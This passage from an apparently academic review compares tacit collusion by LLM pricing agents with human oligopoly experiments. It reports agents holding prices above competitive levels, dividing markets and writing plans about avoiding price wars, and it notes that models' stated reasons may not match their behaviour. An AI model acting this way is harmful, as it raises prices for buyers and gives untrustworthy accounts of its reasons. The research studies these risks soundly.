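These results don't show why prices are high. If the agents collude in the narrow sense, they should avoid cutting prices because they expect retaliation. Fish and colleagues looked for signs of this in the plans their GPT-4 agents wrote.

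The plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. P1 agents wrote 60 percent of the 239, although they wrote slightly less than half of all sentences. Since an agent might mention a price war because it wants to start one, the researchers also used text embeddings to measure whether each of the 239 was closer in meaning to sample sentences such as "Avoid a price war" or "Start a price war". By this measure, 221 were about avoiding one. The method also classified 14 test sentences correctly, but this is a weak check because eight of them were the sample sentences themselves.

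The agents with the higher prices thus wrote more about avoiding price wars, but fewer than three sentences in a thousand mentioned price wars. The plans also may not reveal the agents' real reasons. Fish and colleagues cite several papers on the danger of taking a model's explanations at face value, and their own data give reason for caution. When they sorted the plans into 20 groups by topic, one group was about reducing production costs, which the agents had no way of doing. When they asked GPT-4 directly, it also said that it would not help a seller collude.

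Fish and colleagues devised a test they call implantation to find out whether the written plans affect prices. They reset a finished run to the start of an early period and replaced one agent's plan with a single sentence, for example "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". They also erased the agent's insights, in case these contradicted the new plan. The agent then set a price, which they compared with the price it had set in the same period of the original run. They did this with each of three sentences, for both agents, in periods 2 to 13 of all 42 runs, for a total of 3,024 comparisons.

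The new prices were 0.039 higher on average, or about 9 percent of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price. When the researchers implanted sentences about undercutting the competitor instead, prices fell by 0.038. The researchers also erased the agent's insights in both versions of the test. This might change prices whatever the plan says, so neither number alone measures the effect of the plan, but it cannot explain the difference of 0.077 between the two versions.

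Implantation gives good evidence that a plan influences the next price in the direction its words suggest, but weaker evidence that fear of price wars keeps prices high. The researchers changed plans only in the first 13 periods and looked only at the next price, whereas the high prices to be explained are from periods 251 to 300. Their significance tests also treat the 3,024 comparisons as independent, although all come from the same 42 runs.

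The price-war sentences raised prices by 0.058 under P2 but only 0.020 under P1. Fish and colleagues suggest that P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when their plans didn't mention them. P1 agents may also have had less room to raise prices if their prices were already higher in the early periods.

### Do the agents punish price cuts?

Retaliation should also be visible in the prices themselves. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on the previous period's prices, using periods 101 to 300:

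$$p_{i,t} = k_i + \gamma\,p_{i,t-1} + \theta\,p_{j,t-1} + \varepsilon_{i,t}.$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is the agent's price in period $t$ and $p_{j,t-1}$ is its rival's price one period earlier. The constant $k_i$ captures the agent's usual price level in that run, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is what the equation leaves unexplained. If $\theta$ is positive, the agent tends to lower its price after its rival does. A larger $\gamma$ means its price takes longer to recover. The DeepSeek study estimated the same equation.

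| Model and prompt | Own previous price ($\gamma$) | Rival's previous price ($\theta$) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, P1 | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4, P2 | 0.280 | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, P1 | 0.919 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, P2 | 0.829 | 0.165 |

When a rival cuts its price by 10 cents for one period, a GPT-4 agent with P1 lowers its own price by about 1 cent in the first period afterward, half a cent in the second, and a quarter of a cent in the third. Fish and colleagues see this as consistent with rewards and punishments that fade over several periods. The pattern is stronger under P1, the prompt with the higher prices, as one would expect if punishment keeps prices up.

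But this response is too small to deter undercutting at the prices P1 agents charged. At the monopoly price, a firm gains as much from a small price cut as it would lose from an equal cut by its rival. The P1 response, added up over all later periods, comes to a fifth of the original cut, so the firm that cut its price first keeps about four fifths of its gain. Even without discounting, such a response would make small price cuts unprofitable only at prices up to about 1.56.

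A firm also has reason to follow a price cut even when it isn't trying to punish its rival. Near the Nash price, a firm facing logit demand that cares only about today's profit should answer a 10-cent cut with a cut of about 4 cents, because a lower price has become more profitable. This is four times the response of the P1 agents. A positive $\theta$ therefore doesn't distinguish retaliation from ordinary competition.

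The DeepSeek results add to the doubt. DeepSeek agents responded more strongly to their rival's prices under P2, even though P2 prices averaged below the competitive level. Agents can evidently follow each other's prices closely without keeping them high.

The regression may still miss punishments, because it averages over the small price changes that occur in a normal run, and an agent might react much more strongly to a large, obvious cut. Forcing one agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learning programs, would test this directly. The researchers did something similar when they implanted plans to undercut, but they compared only the altered agent's own price, not its rival's response.

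### Dividing up the market

Firms that sell several products can avoid competing by leaving each product to a different firm. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested whether language model agents do this in a Cournot market with two products, A and B. Two copies of the same model acted as the firms and chose how much of each product to make. If the firms together make $Q$ units of a product, it sells for $100 - Q/2$. In the main setting, one firm can make a unit of A for 40 and a unit of B for 50, and the other has the opposite costs. The agents played for 50 rounds without knowing when the game would end, saw the last 15 rounds, and kept notes as in the GPT-4 experiment.

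In the one-round Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other, both products sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,440. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. But this division is not an equilibrium of the one-round game, because a firm could earn another 200 in a round by also making 20 units of its rival's product.

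Lin and colleagues measured market division with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. It is 0.5 if two firms share a market equally, 0.54 in the Nash equilibrium here, and 1 if one firm has the whole market. They measured harm to buyers by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay, as a fraction of its Nash level. In a GPT-4.1 run that they present as representative, the index reached 1.0 for both products and consumer surplus fell to 0.73 of its Nash level, compared with 0.67 under a perfect cartel. GPT-4.1 agents also divided the market in a run where the costs were 49 and 50, so they didn't need a large cost advantage to specialise.

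Many of the six models the researchers tested could divide the market, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt buyers. Firms can divide a market without charging monopoly prices, because a firm that has a product to itself may still make a lot of it. If each firm makes what it can produce more cheaply, some of the division is also efficient.

Lin and colleagues report that agents never returned to a market they had left, and infer that the agents expected retaliation. The agents' notes only partly support this inference. One GPT-4.1 agent reminded itself to watch for "sudden retaliation", but a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent wrote that "complete specialization may not be optimal long-term" and that it could profitably return to a product it had given up.

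The prompt may also have encouraged the agents to leave. It says that making very little of a product, "or even none", can be justified if this is more profitable, especially when costs are high. Staying out is harder to attribute to the prompt, which also recommends trying changes of 15 to 20 units. An agent that tried this with the abandoned product would have immediately raised its profit. Agents that stayed out may have feared retaliation, or they may have stopped experimenting once they had a strategy that worked.

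## The number of firms in experiments with people

In 1963, Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel had students compete as sellers in pairs and groups of three, and found slightly more collusion in the pairs. Most later experiments without communication also found more collusion in pairs than in larger groups. The cause of this number effect is less clear, because adding a firm usually changes the Nash price and the gain from undercutting as well as the size of the group.

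### Competition in quantities

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, ran Cournot markets with two, three, four and five firms in a single design. With linear demand, $n$ identical firms in Nash equilibrium together produce $n/(n+1)$ of the output at which price would equal cost, while a monopolist produces half of it. Two firms therefore produce 67 percent of that output and five firms produce 83 percent, even without collusion. To remove this difference, the researchers divided each market's output by its Nash output. They also sorted the markets by whether total output was closest to the collusive, Nash or price-equals-cost level.

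Pairs produced somewhat less than the Nash output, so they colluded a little. Groups of three produced about the Nash output. Groups of four and five produced at least that much, and some came close to the output at which price equals cost.

*Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) extended the comparison to six firms. Without communication, output became more collusive when the number of firms fell from six to four, and again from four to two. The effect of group size may depend on who takes part. Waichman and colleagues found in 2014 that pairs chose collusive quantities more often than groups of three, but the difference was not significant among the managers in their sample.

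### Competition in prices, with changing rivals

Pairs also charge more when they have almost no chance to build a relationship. In *Price competition and market concentration* (Dufwenberg and Gneezy, 2000), each participant bid a whole number from 2 to 100. The lowest bidder in a market earned that many points, and the others earned nothing. A hundred points were worth about \$3. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to bid 2, whatever the number of bidders, so the competitive benchmark does not change with group size.

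Most sessions had twelve participants and lasted ten rounds. After participants submitted their bids in each round, a monitor drew the groups at random, and all bids were posted on a blackboard. In a twelve-person session, a participant in a two-firm market had only a one in eleven chance of meeting the same rival in the next round. The researchers ran two sessions of each version of the experiment, including a version that drew pairs from a pool of 24 people.

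| Firms per market | People in the pool | Average winning bid, round 1 | Average winning bid, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 29.7 and 23.0 | 37.8 and 36.0 |
| 3 | 12 | 21.5 and 16.5 | 5.3 and 3.2 |
| 4 | 12 | 24.0 and 6.3 | 2.0 and 2.4 |
| 2 | 24 | 10.4 and 7.4 | 20.5 and 24.3 |

Part of the difference arises because the lowest of four bids tends to be lower than the lowest of two. But people in larger groups also bid less. In the last round, the average bid was about 49 in pairs from the pool of twelve and between 12 and 21 in groups of three and four, with no clear difference between those two sizes.

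In one session with pairs, bidding recovered from a price war. Winning bids had fallen to 16 by round six. In round seven, two people who had each bid 100 were matched by chance and split the 100 points, and bids across the room climbed in the following rounds. In a session with groups of four, one participant bid 100 in each of the first three rounds, and by round five half the room was doing the same. But the average winning bid got no higher than 28 and then collapsed, because a single low bidder can undercut the other three.

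Dufwenberg and Gneezy suggest an explanation that does not depend on retaliation. Suppose each rival bids 100 with a small probability $\varepsilon$, by mistake or in hope, and otherwise bids 2. Against one rival with $\varepsilon=0.05$, a bid of 99 earns 4.95 points on average and a bid of 2 earns 1.05. Against two rivals, 99 wins only if both of them bid 100, which happens once in 400 rounds on average, so it earns an average of 0.25 and a bid of 2 earns 0.70. By the same calculation, bidding 99 pays if $\varepsilon$ is above about 1 percent with two firms, 9 percent with three and 18 percent with four. Strategic uncertainty has a similar effect in repeated games, where a firm also needs more confidence in each rival as the group grows. Dufwenberg and Gneezy offer their explanation as an illustration, not as a model that fits their data. It shows why bidding 2 can break down among pairs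 but does not predict where their bids will end up.

### From two firms to three, and from three to four

Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with two experiments of their own, with 368 participants. They report that collusion falls from two firms to three and again from three to four, under both price and quantity competition, and whether or not the firms are alike. Horstmann's 2016 thesis, which also draws on a meta-analysis and two experiments, had instead concluded that markets with three and four firms were equally competitive.

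In the published article, Horstmann and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research could not establish a difference between three firms and four, so their evidence for it must come mainly from the new experiments. A difference that appears in one analysis but not in a similar one is probably small. The drop in collusion from two firms to three is much easier to find.

Horstmann's thesis has detailed data on that drop. Fixed groups of two or three students competed in prices or quantities, either over 60 separate periods or in continuous time for about half an hour. Each student saw every rival's choices and profits. The table gives the price index, or the same index applied to quantities, and excludes the first and last sixth of each session.

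| Firms choose | Timing | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Separate periods | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Prices | Continuous | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Quantities | Separate periods | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Quantities | Continuous | 0.84 | 0.42 |

Each figure averages 11 to 13 markets, and markets of the same kind varied widely. Across all 96 markets, adding a third firm lowered the index by 0.18 (standard error 0.05). Collusion was high for people who could not talk, and even three firms got about halfway to the monopoly level.

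Measured collusion depends heavily on the benchmark. Engel (2015), in *Tacit Collusion*, put the results of 140 papers on a common scale. His 2007 meta-study had measured deviations from the Nash equilibrium, but this time he measured from the Walrasian outcome, where price equals marginal cost, because buyers pay too much even when firms play Nash. He illustrates the scale with one of Fouraker and Siegel's markets, in which three firms together produced 48.1 units on average. The collusive output was 30, the Nash output 45 and the Walrasian output 60. The result is 40 percent collusive on Engel's scale. The index measured from the Nash output is −0.21, which means the firms were more competitive than the theory predicts.

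Engel's scale suits an authority that wants to know how much a merger would hurt buyers, but it combines the effect of the number of firms on coordination with its effect on the Nash equilibrium. Cournot firms with linear demand that played the Nash equilibrium exactly would score 0.67 with two firms, 0.50 with three and 0.40 with four, so the score would fall without any change in how well they coordinated. A similar problem arises whenever a study reports only that prices fell. In Brandts's *Price competition under cost uncertainty*, prices fell as the number of firms rose from two to four, but the static theory had predicted a fall, because firms that don't know their rivals' costs compete harder when they have more rivals.

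### Separating the number of firms from the incentives

Sonntag and Zizzo (2014), in *Institutional authority and collusion*, give two reasons why coordination itself may be harder in a large group. First, one firm's price or output is a weaker signal that it wants to collude. Second, a firm cannot punish only the firm that cheated, because a lower price or a larger output also hurts the firms that kept to the scheme.

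Incentives also change when a firm enters. In 1988, Isaac and Walker separated the effect of incentives from that of group size in public goods games, where each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot. Contributions fell when the group grew from four people to ten, but each person in the larger group also got back less of every contribution. When Isaac and Walker held that return constant, the effect of group size disappeared.

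Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, a discussion paper from Osaka University, applied the same idea to oligopoly. They wanted to separate the number of firms from incentives and from focality, the pull of options that stand out, such as round numbers or the middle of a range. In their markets, firm $i$ makes $q_i$ units at a cost of 1 each and sells them at

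$$p_i = 81 - q_i - \theta\sum_{j\neq i} q_j,$$

or at zero if this is negative. In the standard markets, $\theta=1$, so a firm's price depends on the rivals' total output. In what the researchers call normalized markets, $\theta=3/(n-1)$, so it depends on their average output. A lone rival then affects the price as much as three rivals together would. This keeps the collusive, Nash and Walrasian outputs per firm, and the profits at each of them, the same for two, three and four firms.

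The incentive to cheat also stays the same. Hanaki and Masiliūnas measure it with the Friedman index $F$, which is the extra profit from collusion divided by the extra profit from the best deviation. A grim trigger deters cheating when the discount factor is at least $1/(1+F)$.

Participants chose an output from 0 to 50 in standard markets and from 8 to 24 in normalized markets. The narrower range put the Nash output in the middle and limited the gains from taking turns at high and low output. Participants in normalized markets saw their options labelled 0 to 16, so that none of the three benchmarks fell on a round number. Higher labels meant higher output for half the participants and lower output for the rest.

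The researchers recruited 360 people at the Université Côte d'Azur. Groups stayed together for 20 rounds, and participants had 30 seconds for each decision. They had a payoff table and a calculator, and could look up every firm's output and profit from the previous round. The Nash profit was 386 points in every type of market.

| | Standard, 2 firms | Standard, 4 firms | Normalized, 2 firms | Normalized, 3 firms | Normalized, 4 firms |
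|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive output per firm | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Nash output per firm | 26.7 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Walrasian output per firm | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Threshold discount factor | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Number of markets | 18 | 15 | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Actual output ÷ Nash output | 1.02 | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Average profit | 340 | 230 | 387 | 371 | 372 |

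The standard markets reproduced the number effect, but the normalized markets did not. In the regression, moving from two firms to four raised the output ratio by 0.28 in standard markets and by 0.02 in normalized ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the normalized markets reaches only to about 0.05, so small samples do not explain the absence of the effect.

Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that changes in incentives or focality, not the number of firms itself, drive the number effect. But their two kinds of four-firm market differ only in the options on offer and the labels. In both, $\theta$ is 1 and a given combination of outputs earns the same profits, yet the output ratio was 1.30 in one and 1.00 in the other. Differences in the incentive to collude cannot explain this gap, which is as large as the whole number effect in the standard markets.

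Simple errors could explain why output exceeds the Nash level with four firms but not with two. The researchers used a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people usually choose the more profitable outputs but sometimes choose poor ones, and never collude or punish each other. In a standard four-firm market, the Nash output of 16 lies near the bottom of the range from 0 to 50, so most errors raise output. With two firms it lies near the middle, and errors roughly cancel. At a noise level close to the one that best fits the data, the model predicts an output ratio of 1.29 with four firms and 1.00 with two, almost exactly what the researchers observed.

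The labels had a larger effect than the number of firms. Reversing the labels changed the output ratio by 0.09, mostly because participants favoured the option labelled 10, which was a fairly competitive output under one labelling and a fairly collusive one under the other.

Group size affected how much outputs varied. In normalized markets, individual choices were closer to the collusive output than to the Nash output in 5.8 of the 20 rounds with two firms, 4.1 with three and 3.0 with four. Pairs also made more extreme choices at the high end, so average output hardly differed with group size. Counting only collusive choices would therefore have suggested that collusion falls as the number of firms rises. In a revised version of the paper, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022) attribute the pattern to feedback. The average output of three rivals is steadier than the output of one, so very high or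 very low outputs are less often the best reply.

Almost nobody colluded, which is a more serious limitation. Even in the standard two-firm markets, firms produced slightly more than the Nash output and earned less than the Nash profit. If larger groups find it harder to start or maintain collusion, the effect of group size should appear mainly in markets where some groups do collude.

Horstmann's pairs did collude, and his data do not fit an explanation based on incentives or focality alone. He placed the collusive choice at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 in every market, so it was equally prominent for two firms and three, and he scaled profits to keep the Nash profit the same. With his demand parameters, the discount factor needed to sustain full collusion rises from 0.57 to 0.64 under price competition when a third firm enters, but only from 0.52 to 0.54 under quantity competition. Yet collusion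 fell at least as much in the quantity markets. So the number of firms probably has some effect of its own among people who are able to collude. However, the Nash choice also moved when the third firm entered, and no experiment has yet produced as much collusion as Horstmann's while using the Osaka controls.

### When more firms do not mean less collusion

If large groups collude less because they cannot single out a cheat, letting firms punish a particular rival should raise collusion most in large groups. Roux and Thöni (2015), in *Collusion among many firms*, tested this in Cournot markets of two, four, six and eight firms. Without punishment, they found the usual number effect, with less collusion in larger markets. When firms could punish a particular rival, collusion rose in markets of every size, and among markets of four or more firms, the increase grew with the number of firms. The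 number effect thus depends partly on firms' inability to target a cheat in ordinary markets, where a price war hits everyone.

In some static models, prices rise with the number of firms, which works against the number effect. This can happen when only some customers compare prices, because a firm with many rivals has little chance of being the cheapest and may do better by charging more to the customers who don't compare. Orzen (2008), in *Counterintuitive number effects in experimental oligopolies*, tested such a market with two and four firms. When participants met new rivals at random, prices rose with the number of firms, as the theory predicts. When the same firms met repeatedly (fixed matching), pairs charged substantially more than under random matching, but groups of four charged about the same. The predicted increase disappeared, and towards the end pairs had the higher prices.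 Comparing random and fixed matching isolates the effect of repetition better than prices under fixed matching alone could.

In other markets, a group of any size may settle on a price that bears little relation to the benchmarks. Abbink and Brandts (2008), in *24. Pricing in Bertrand competition with increasing marginal costs*, studied firms whose costs per unit rise with output. Undercutting is less attractive in such a market because the lowest-priced firm has to serve all the demand at a high cost, and many different prices are Nash equilibria. Average prices fell as the number of firms rose from two to four. But with three or four firms the most common market price was 24, which no standard equilibrium theory singles out. A simple model in which firms imitate the most successful seller can produce this price, as can a focal point. In three further treatments, Abbink and Brandts found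 that both imitation and the focal point influenced prices, and that imitation dominated in large markets with long interaction. Their imitation model predicts that prices eventually fall to the Walrasian level, so even a stable price of 24 might later fall.

Much longer games give three firms time to learn to collude. *From Imitation to Collusion*, a study in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, ran Cournot markets for 1,200 periods with people who did not know the profit formula but saw every firm's output and profit. Output was highly competitive within 50 periods and began to fall after about 100. Pairs eventually came close to full collusion, and groups of three often colluded strongly too. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the experiment and found the same for pairs, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and average output in those markets stayed above the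 Nash level throughout.

### The number effect as a testable statement

The experiments support the prediction that, in a repeated market, the average collusion index, measured from the static Nash equilibrium, is higher with two firms than with four. If a pair colludes as well as Horstmann's students did, adding a third firm should lower the index by roughly 0.2. The evidence for a further drop from three firms to four is so uncertain that finding no such drop would not count against the prediction.

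The prediction applies when the same firms meet throughout, see each other's past choices, cannot exchange messages and cannot punish one rival without hurting the rest. The ban on messages is necessary because communication lets even large groups collude. Researchers must recalculate the Nash benchmark for each number of firms, and it should fall at a similar point in the range of available choices each time. Otherwise, random errors alone can make collusion appear to vary with the number of firms. Pairs must also collude to some extent. If they price at the Nash level, finding that additional firms have no effect shows only that there was no collusion to disrupt.

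## The number of agents in language model markets

Among people, pairs collude more than groups of four, but when Calvano and colleagues added firms to their Q-learning markets in 2020, the programs continued to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* contains the most direct test for language model agents. The researchers ran the logit market with two, three, four and five copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open reasoning model, and kept the rest of the design fixed.

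Each agent knew how many sellers there were and saw all prices from the last 100 periods. Its prompt gave a discount factor of 0.95. The researchers ran ten games for each group size. A game ended once prices had converged, meaning that for 100 periods in a row no two prices differed by more than 5 percent of the lowest one. Games that did not converge stopped after 1,000 periods. The last two columns of the table below use each market's own benchmarks.

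| Agents | Average price | Periods to convergence | Reported price elevation | Elevation above own Nash price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 195 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 208 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 542 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | none by 1,000 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

The reported price elevations all use 1.47, the Nash price for two firms, as their baseline. But the Nash price falls as firms enter, to 1.31 with five. On this scale, five firms that all charged 1.47 would count as fully competitive, although each would earn about 50 percent more than its Nash profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* avoids this problem by calculating a new benchmark when it adds a third firm that prices at random.

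After the correction, four agents priced as far above their Nash price as two did, in percentage terms, and five agents priced 15 percent above theirs rather than the reported 3 percent. The price index still falls steeply from three agents to five, so this model does collude less in larger groups. But five agents did not return to competitive pricing, although they appeared to before the correction.

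### Problems with the five-agent result

Even the corrected figure for five agents is too low, because when a game did not converge, the researchers recorded the lowest final-period price instead of the average across firms. If the other four firms each charged 5 percent more than the lowest-priced firm, the average price would be 1.57 and the price index 0.33.

The failure to converge is also weak evidence that five agents could not collude. The criterion measures whether firms charge similar prices, regardless of how high those prices are. Pairs of agents told to care only about current profit met it at the Nash price, and did so sooner than the patient pairs.

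Random deviations also make larger groups less likely to meet the convergence criterion. Suppose each firm independently strays from the common price in 1 percent of periods. Two firms then have a 13 percent chance of completing a given 100 periods without a deviation, while five firms have a chance of less than 1 percent. A group of five could therefore hold a high price nearly all the time and still take far longer than a pair to count as converged.

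Ending games at convergence creates another difference between the groups. The two-agent prices come from games that lasted about 195 periods, and the five-agent prices come from period 1,000. Lee decided against stopping games early because a pilot showed that this would miss late price changes, more for some models than for others. The pairs' prices might also have changed if they had kept playing.

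### Why three agents charged more than two

The agents differ most clearly from the human subjects in their response to a third firm. Adding one lowered the index by about 0.2 among Horstmann's students but raised it by 0.27 among the agents. Three agents charged the joint-monopoly price on average.

This may be because the joint-monopoly price for three firms, with the standard parameter values, is exactly 2.00, which is also an obvious round number to choose. One agent justified a price of \$2.00 by writing that it "aligns with competitors' pricing strategies", which does not suggest that it had calculated the most profitable price. If the pairs had also settled on 2.00, their price index would have been 1.17, and adding a third firm would have appeared to reduce prices relative to the benchmarks. Rescaling all money amounts, as Fish and colleagues did, so that the monopoly price is no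 longer a round number would show whether three agents find the monopoly price or just choose round numbers.

Strategic uncertainty fits the decline from three agents to five better than the incentive constraint does. A firm needs more than twice as much confidence in each rival with five firms as with three. The incentive constraint can't explain the decline, because firms this patient satisfy it in all four markets.

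The researchers also favour strategic uncertainty as an explanation, based on the agents' written reasoning. With three sellers, the agents wrote confidently about matching each other's prices. With four, they wrote more about testing prices, and with five, they expressed concern about being undercut. But these passages were selected from representative runs. Strategic uncertainty also cannot explain the whole pattern, because it implies that pairs should collude most easily.

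It's also unclear whether other models would behave the same way. The researchers repeated some of their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, but only in pairs. Two patient copies charged 2.31 on average, well above the two-firm monopoly price of 1.92, so the number of agents could affect that model's prices quite differently.

### Four copies of the same model

Lee's markets always had four firms. When all four used the same model, the results depended heavily on the model. Each row below summarises 20 runs. Lee classes a run as near-monopoly if its collusion index is at least 0.6, and as overpriced if its average price is more than 0.30 above the monopoly price.

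| Model | Collusion index (95% interval) | Price index | Near-monopoly runs | Overpriced runs | Runs with settled prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.88) | 0.80 | 17 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 (0.54 to 0.87) | 1.33 | 16 | 4 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.45) | 0.24 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 (−0.45 to 0.17) | 1.78 | 4 | 14 | 0 |

In 14 runs with GPT-5 nano, prices drifted up to between 2.80 and 3.20, so far above the monopoly price of 2.05 that profits fell below the Nash level. In two other runs, prices fell below cost. The collusion index was therefore negative, but this does not mean that the agents competed. Their plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other firms' prices, so prices followed whichever firm had changed its price last.

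The DeepSeek average is misleading in a different way, because few runs were close to it. Half of the 20 runs ended near the Nash price after a series of one-cent undercuts, and the other half settled between 1.60 and 2.20. Lee used the same settings for all of them, so in a study with only a few runs per condition, this variation could easily look like an effect of group size.

Lee's experiment has no two-firm markets, so it measures how much four agents collude but not how the number of agents affects collusion. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 might collude almost perfectly, which would fit the human pattern, or they might collude no more than four copies do. Results for pairs from other studies can't show which is right, because the models, prompts and market histories differ.

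In the quantity markets of Huck, Normann and Oechssler, groups of four people produced at least the Nash output, so they did not collude. In Lee's market, where firms set prices, four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 colluded in every run. The type of market may partly explain the difference, but some models can clearly collude in groups of four.

Prices varied more with the choice of model than with the number of DeepSeek agents. Lee's price indices range from 0.24 to 1.78 across models with four firms, but only from 0.26 to 1.00 as the number of DeepSeek copies rises from two to five.

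The way these prices form suggests that group size might affect models differently from people. Every Claude agent opened at 2.50 and every Gemini agent at 3.00. Their prices fell for up to 30 periods, then mostly stopped moving. After that, the agents seldom punished price cuts. Across all of Lee's markets, including those with several models, Gemini agents lowered their price in the period after a rival undercut them only 22 percent of the time, and Claude agents only 18 percent.

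If prices depend mainly on where agents start and when they stop adjusting, the usual reasons to expect the number of firms to affect prices are much weaker. Group size could still matter because each additional firm might cut its price during the initial descent. Opening prices might also depend on the number of firms given in the prompt, but that number was always four in Lee's experiment.

### Identical products and quantity competition

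Bichler and colleagues placed groups of three and four agents in a market with identical products. A firm that undercuts its rivals in such a market wins all the sales, so collusion should be harder with four firms than with three.

The two runs showed the opposite, with four agents eventually holding a higher price than three. The price ceiling was 0.36, and prices up to 0.113 counted as competitive. With three agents, the market price repeatedly fell towards the competitive level and jumped back up, averaging 0.26 over the last 100 periods. With four agents, early attempts to raise prices failed, but from period 74 all four charged 0.36 and shared the profit equally.

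Bichler and colleagues warn that these single runs do not estimate the effect of market size. The difference between the single runs could well be due to chance, given how much Lee's DeepSeek runs varied. The four-agent run does show that four agents can hold the highest possible price for more than 200 periods without exchanging messages, even when any of them could take the whole market by undercutting.

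*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* reports results for markets in which two or five firms choose quantities, with GPT-4 running every firm. In nine runs with two identical firms, average prices ranged from 10 percent to more than 80 percent above the Nash price. In three runs with five firms, they were 12 to 32 percent above it. This difference may be due to the number of firms, but it may also be due to the five firms being unequal, with Nash market shares from 5 to 35 percent.

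Costs also changed, because the researchers set them so that the Nash price would be 1 in both markets. The two equal firms each had a unit cost of 0.50, and the five unequal firms had unit costs between 0.65 and 0.95. Any of these changes could have affected prices.

The results are also hard to place on a common scale. Buyers in this market spend the same total amount whatever the price, so a single owner of all the firms could always earn more by producing less. This means there is no joint-monopoly price from which to calculate a price index. Total output can still be compared with the Nash level. Based on the reported prices, it was 9 to about 45 percent lower with two firms and 11 to 24 percent lower with five. The ranges overlap, and most of the difference between two and five firms comes from the pairs that cut output most.

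As in Lee's markets, the level of output stands out more than its change with the number of agents. Five GPT-4 agents together produced less than the Nash output, whereas the groups of five people that Huck, Normann and Oechssler studied did not. Among the agents, the four larger firms produced less than their Nash quantities, but the smallest produced more and earned more than twice its Nash profit. Its output was too small to affect the price much. Behaviour was similar in a market with six unequal firms.

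### Larger groups in auctions and social dilemmas

Some studies have tested groups of five or more agents outside these oligopoly models. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five sellers and five buyers, all language models, make offers in a market. The sellers can also message each other. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) used this market for a pilot with GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model. In all five sessions, the five sellers asked the same price as each other every hour.

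The pilot's setup favored that agreement. The sellers could chat, and a simulated chief executive pressed them for higher margins. Each buyer and seller could trade only one lot per hour, so a seller had nothing to gain by undercutting the others. Every session had five sellers, so the pilot does not show whether fewer sellers would have agreed more easily.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied group size in three games where individual and group interests conflict. In the public goods game, players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits only if at least half of the players contribute. In the commons game, players harvest a resource that runs out if they take too much.

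Each model wrote strategies in words, with instructions to be either selfish or mindful of the group, and then turned them into computer code that chose the moves during play. The researchers simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users who earned more. The table shows the resulting welfare, where 0 percent is the worst possible total payoff and 100 percent the best.

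| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Commons | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game run by Willis and colleagues, cooperation collapsed in large groups, but the incentive to contribute also fell as groups grew. Each player receives an equal share of twice the total contributions, so a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.50 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Because Willis and colleagues didn't hold this return constant, which Isaac and Walker had done with people, their results can't separate the effect of group size from the effect of the incentive.

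The collapse also depends partly on imitation. Without it, group-minded strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini managed the commons well in groups of every size, up to 256, but those from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite achieved only half the possible welfare in groups of 64. A pricing agent that has to maximise its own firm's profit is more like the selfish strategies. When selfish strategies were the majority in a commons group, the Claude and GPT strategies did worse as the group grew.

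Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that agents can also cooperate without responding to their situation. Six copies of a model contributed to a pool over ten rounds. If the pool missed its target, the players lost their remaining money with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 1. Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share of the target at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, although this could only cost them money.

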